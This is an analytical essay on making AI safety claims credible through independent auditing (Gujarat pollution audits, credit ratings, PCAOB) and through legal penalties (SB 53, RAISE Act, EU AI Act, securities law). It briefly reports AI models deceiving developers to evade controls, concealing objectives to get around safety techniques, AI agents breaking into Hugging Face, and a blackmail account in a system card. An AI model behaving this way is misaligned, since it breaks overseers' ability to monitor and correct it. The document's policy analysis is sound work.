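Even if AI companies could no longer withhold bad audit reports, they could still hire an auditor who was likely to write a favorable one. The problem is much older than AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

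### How payment can bias an honest auditor

An auditor can favour a client without lying. Much of an audit is small judgements, such as whether a fault is serious enough to report or whether to insist on another week of testing. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to settle them in the client's favour, and may not notice doing so. Brundage and colleagues point out that forbidding payment based on findings isn't enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on what it finds.

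The company can also get a favourable report without influencing any auditor. Suppose four out of five honest firms would judge its safeguards inadequate, but the fifth, which has always set a lower standard, would pass them. If the company hires the fifth, the public reads a favourable report, and the most lenient firm earns money to expand.

Staff who move between auditor and client are another problem. An evaluator who wants a job at an AI company has a reason not to antagonize it. One who recently left an AI company may be checking friends' work and may still own shares in the company, as many experts on frontier AI do.

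### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories likely to cause heavy pollution to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, since no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report.

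Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably reporting measurements they had never made.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in an experiment with all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

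| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy in the second year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the ordinary system. The ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors more widely, so the auditors were evidently making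 up figures that wouldn't attract attention.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The changed system cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were less likely to report compliance at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

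The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the changed system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the cut at 28%. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. More truthful audits changed behaviour where they made severe penalties likely. The board usually took severe action against factories at more than ten times the limit, but it seldom threatened to close those slightly over it.

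Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody re-checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee or return part of it to the factory. If the factory still picks the auditor, re-checks do little to reduce the value of a reputation for leniency. Two years may also be too short to show whether re-checkers would start colluding with auditors.

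Gujarat adopted random assignment and set fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the study's funders, reports that the board had still not introduced independent on-site re-checks. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the auditors have gone back to inventing figures. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the reform but kept their existing rules.

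### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower pays for the grade and investors read it for free, so the agency's customer wants a high grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many securities that were built from risky mortgages and later collapsed in value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect such mistakes to the agencies' commercial interests. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The grades differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

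In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that corporate bond ratings were less reliable where agencies faced more competition, although many policymakers had expected competition to make the agencies more careful. They measured competition by the market share of Fitch, a third agency in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades were a poorer guide to bond prices and defaults. In one calculation, companies with low grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high grades when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when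 it was large.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from that reputation later, and that a new competitor reduces those profits. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so a careless agency can go undetected for a long time. AI auditors have a similar problem, since a catastrophe they called unlikely may not happen for years even if they were badly wrong.

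Other economists dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) allowed for the possibility that Fitch grew fastest in industries that differed in other ways, and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. Even if competition did no harm, there is little sign that it removed the conflict of interest. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Anthropic's shareholders might be just as unhappy to read a bad audit. More audit firms would relieve the shortage of evaluators, but they would not necessarily be stricter if AI companies chose among them.

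### What changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen was the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron had been paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees by upsetting Enron, and it was also checking work it had helped to design.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Each year the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms and publishes more than 150 inspection reports. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) credits this pressure with substantially improving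 audits. But Brundage and colleagues note that inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking and that audits remain poor at detecting deliberate fraud.

But companies still pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left the requirement out of the law.

The PCAOB avoids the same conflict because it is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on public companies and broker-dealers, so the firms it inspects can't take their business elsewhere. But an overseer funded this way may still depend on politicians. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, and in January 2026 it cut that budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and reduced the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board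 had recently survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. CLS Blue Sky Blog now asks whether the board's new leaders are softening their findings about the biggest firms.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

The engineering colleges could catch false reports because they could repeat the same measurement. A second team of evaluators could do this for some claims about AI, such as by rerunning a fifth of the hacking tests on the same version of a model or checking that a reported way past its safeguards works. But no instrument measures whether the risk of catastrophe is "low", and two honest auditors with the same evidence might disagree. A bonus for matching the second auditor would then reward auditors for agreeing, whether or not they were right.

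Outsiders could still look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors, a cluster of results just below the limit. METR's figure of 1.97 for the speed-up of Anthropic's research, just under the company's threshold of 2, means little by itself. But if audits of many companies kept placing models just below the thresholds at which the companies had promised to act, the results would deserve suspicion.

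The small size of the industry is another obstacle. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, while only a few organisations can audit a frontier AI company. Financial audit rules often treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each.

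Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator independent either, as AISI found when Anthropic bypassed it with Mythos 5.1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reserves its highest grade of independence for auditors who have enforceable rights of access and are appointed and paid by someone other than the company they audit.

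*Who Audits Whom* also describes a kind of dependence that did not exist in Gujarat. If an auditor uses AI tools built on the company's own model, both may miss the same faults. Suppose the company's checks and the auditor's tools each miss 10% of faults. Both will miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Auditors already need AI tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

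### Remedies for AI

A common fund for paying auditors would be easy to afford. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would raise about $8 million a year, enough for even the deepest audits that Brundage and colleagues costed. They list such levies and regulator-run funds among the alternatives to payment by the company, but recommend none of them yet because they have so little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. A fund would prevent a company from threatening to withhold an auditor's payment, but it would do much less to make the auditor independent if the company still chose which auditor to hire.

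An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to "annually retain a third party" for an audit starting in 2028. The law appears to let developers choose and pay their own auditors, as in Gujarat's original arrangement.

Random assignment is less effective when there are few auditors, but it would still help. With three qualified auditors, a company would have a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient one, whereas now it can choose that auditor. Each assignment should probably last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complicated businesses for the same reason. If an audit needs specialists, an outside body could assign only the lead auditor.

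Insurers have a financial reason to pay for accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but this reason is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for an auditor who can tell them apart. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that demands a strict audit may lose business to one that doesn't.

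Disclosing financial ties takes little effort and should be routine, but it only alerts readers that a report may be biased, and they still can't tell how much to correct for it. Barring auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit would remove one source of bias, and such rules may soon be needed. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice.

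Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a client, would be harder to enforce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many of the other qualified people work for AI companies. As a compromise, they suggest letting a company's recent employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it. That seems reasonable if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to question it.

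Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work, and have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. Even where nobody can measure the risk itself, it could check whether an auditor had tested the version on sale and recorded every request the company refused. To make the body harder to capture, they propose funding it from several sources, having several governments appoint its board, and drawing many members from outside both AI and auditing. The recent cuts at the PCAOB are a good reason to involve more than one government.

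An overseer of this kind can discipline auditors, but it can't help them if companies refuse them access. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will approve evaluators that show expertise and independence. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require any AI developer to use one.

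## Legal penalties for false statements about safety

A state can punish any company within its jurisdiction for lying, whereas an auditor can check only a company that lets it in. If the penalty for a false announcement is large enough, readers have more reason to believe what companies say. The penalties AI companies face range from a fine that the largest earn back in minutes to billions of dollars in liability. The heaviest come from securities laws much older than the AI industry.

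### California's SB 53

California has come closest to specifically banning false safety announcements. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act's central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

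California's frontier AI law prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban also covers claims about whether a company follows its own published safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

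California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers exaggeration as well as concealment. A company that announced its model could kill thousands, knowing it was harmless, would break the law. So if the strongest version of the marketing theory is true, companies are breaking California law. Milder versions don't imply this, because an executive who overestimates a danger out of fear is acting in good faith. Many announcements also fall outside the ban. For instance, a count of the software flaws a model has found is not in itself a claim about catastrophic risk.

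The fine is small for a company as large as Anthropic. A finding that it had lied about a catastrophe would probably hurt it more than the fine would.

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Making such frameworks legally enforceable, as SB 53 does, is useful, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer.

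Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds of incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did not physically hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so the law would have required a report only if the break-in met the fourth definition, and whether it did is debatable. The reports are confidential, so they inform officials more than the public.

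SB 53 protects employees who contradict their employer, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A publicist who knew that a launch announcement was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect anyone for posting on social media, as Coxon did.

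### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The attorney general will be able to sue large developers for false statements or missed reports, but private citizens will not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators first set the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators also dropped whistleblower protection and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE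 Act)*.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

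The Act punishes companies for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but unlike California's law, it does not generally ban them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the code send the Commission detailed reports on their models and publish at most a summary. European officials may therefore have good reason to believe a company's safety report, but people who read its blog are protected only by ordinary consumer law, which is weaker.

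| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
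| Protection for employees who report | Staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the Act itself | The EU's whistleblower directive, since August 2026 |

In 2026, the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue. The limit will rise steeply in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026 alone is about $850 million, using Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

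### What a prospectus is worth as evidence

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if this document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't use this defense.

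Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $83 each, and the price falls to $63 when investors learn of a safety failure that the prospectus concealed. The buyers could claim about $2 billion, two thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The company would owe less if it proved that something else had caused part of the fall.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not certify that a prospectus is accurate before investors buy shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A company may therefore go unpunished for a false prospectus until investors lose money and sue.

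The law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. If they leave one out and it happens, investors may sue, but hardly anyone sues over a listed danger that never happened. Specific warnings can also protect optimistic forecasts, because courts ask whether the document as a whole would have misled a reasonable investor. Readers learn little about the size of a danger from a warning that nearly every careful lawyer would include whether the danger was large or small.

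The length of a company's risk disclosures is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, more than three times as many as Meta, and few people think it is that much more dangerous. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that such a document covers what investors could lose but includes little about the risks to everyone else, and he wants a second prospectus for the public.

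Some statements in a risk section are much better evidence than others. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. Lawyers therefore have to be careful about saying that something "could" happen. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic reported in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. This statement describes something that has already happened, it makes the product look worse, and Anthropic had little reason to invent it.

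Anthropic's filing can be compared with what its chief executive has said elsewhere:

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | Its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Keeping models under control | With the right choices, "we can make them very small", meaning the risks | Its ability to measure whether models are aligned "may decline" |
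| AI that improves itself | Full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous" | By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic will lose to rivals |

The statements in these pairs don't strictly contradict each other. "Could pose" is true at any probability above zero, and AI can do much of a company's research without reaching full self-improvement. But an investor who read only the prospectus would not learn that the chief executive had put the chance of extinction at one in ten or more, and a voter who read only his recent essays might not realise how much the business depends on AI improving AI. The legal risk made Anthropic admit weaknesses that an essay can leave out, but it did not make the filing more candid about how large the danger is.

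Public statements by employees can also make a filing more honest. Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI pointed out that if the company played down the risk of extinction, one of its own senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. That researcher was Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% for that risk was widely reported in September.

A separate antifraud rule covers what executives say outside the prospectus, including in interviews and essays, but investors who sue under it have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule would be hard to use against Amodei's vague promise to spend "as long as is necessary" on making models safe, because a promise is fraudulent only if the speaker did not mean to keep it. Courts also assume that no sensible investor relies on vague praise, so a company can probably call itself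 responsible without much legal risk.

Under securities law, a whistleblower whose tip leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from contacting the SEC. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this. The programme is useful mainly when a false statement about safety also misleads investors.

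### Cases about exaggerated AI

The SEC has punished companies for "AI washing", which means overstating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had said it used clients' data to make investment predictions, but it had not built the ability to do so. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how often its system for taking restaurant orders needed human help, but it imposed no fine. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them.

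These companies claimed that their software did work that it didn't do, and an investigator could check that against their records. Whether a model is "too dangerous to release", by contrast, depends partly on judgement. American courts punish a statement of opinion mainly when the speaker did not believe it or made it misleading by leaving out facts. The cases are therefore a better precedent for false claims about how many flaws a model found, or how much of an attack it carried out alone, than for pessimistic forecasts.

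The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act on more of the companies' safety announcements. It began sending demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI before there was any finding against them over their practices. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

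The request for marketing materials could let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It would not have to show that the company meant to mislead them. For a first offence the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop. Each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

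The inquiry has a political side. Anthropic is in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models, and it warned in its prospectus that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny. If officials choose their targets for political reasons, whether a company is investigated is weak evidence of whether it lied.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks and on the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products as inevitable.

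The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No defendant had responded by the following day. The case is difficult because private parties must show that they lost money or property, and a judge may think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

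The suit nevertheless makes warnings legally riskier, since a plaintiff may quote an executive's next remark about extinction to a judge. A warning issued despite that risk is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than one that carries no risk. But the risk is just as great when the warning is true, so it doesn't separate honest speakers from dishonest ones.

Executives may risk a lawsuit by calling on rivals to slow AI development together, as well as by warning about AI while continuing to build it. In September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

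### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would rely more on checking safety statements and less on punishing false ones. The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to review the largest developers. These organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 90 days could cost up to $90 million, a much stronger deterrent than a single fine under SB 53.

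The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some in the industry object to its auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Amodei made his own proposals on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside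 each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the industry as a whole advanced.

"No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," Amodei wrote. This is a notable concession from a chief executive accused of using safety as a brand, though regulation may also suit a company that can afford to comply. How much power officials would gain depends on the details. In October, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) described draft legislation from Anthropic that would let the government block any model posing an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Few evaluators could prove such a risk before a release.

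Anthropic has also begun to apply some of the principles to itself. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model help improve future ones, and it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps slow its work and may reduce its sales. But Anthropic can abandon them, as it abandoned its earlier promise to pause.

### Penalties and candour

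Any penalty large enough to deter lies may also discourage honest statements. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since saying nothing is probably safest.

A fine large enough to deter false assurances can also discourage honest disclosures. In a hypothetical case, a dishonest company gains $10 million from a false assurance and has a 30% chance of being caught. Only a fine above about $33 million will deter it, because 30% of $33 million is roughly $10 million. An honest company gains $200,000 in goodwill by disclosing one of its own failures, but runs a 5% risk that a court will wrongly find its account misleading. Any fine above $4 million, including one large enough to deter the dishonest company, would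 give the honest company a financial reason to stay silent.

If better evidence reduced the honest company's risk of a wrongful finding to 0.5%, it would speak as long as the fine was below $40 million. A fine between $33 million and $40 million would then deter the dishonest company from lying without silencing the honest one. Reliable records and competent auditors therefore make heavy fines less likely to silence honest companies. SB 53's limit of $1 million is too low in this example to deter the dishonest company or silence the honest one.

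Legislators can also make disclosure mandatory. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and assessments of catastrophic risk, and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Such a law makes silence illegal too, but companies can still comply with bland statements. The disclosures most at risk are those that no law requires, such as the Claude Opus 4 system card's account of blackmail, or Anthropic's search through its old test records for break-ins that nobody else had noticed. A safe harbour for prompt reports, like the one aviation regulators give pilots, would protect such disclosures without excusing lies.

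In practice, these laws add more credibility to assurances of safety than to warnings of danger. A company that calls its model safe shortly before a disaster may have to answer to a state attorney general, the FTC and its own shareholders. A company that calls a harmless model dangerous could in theory have to answer to them too, but there will seldom be victims to complain.
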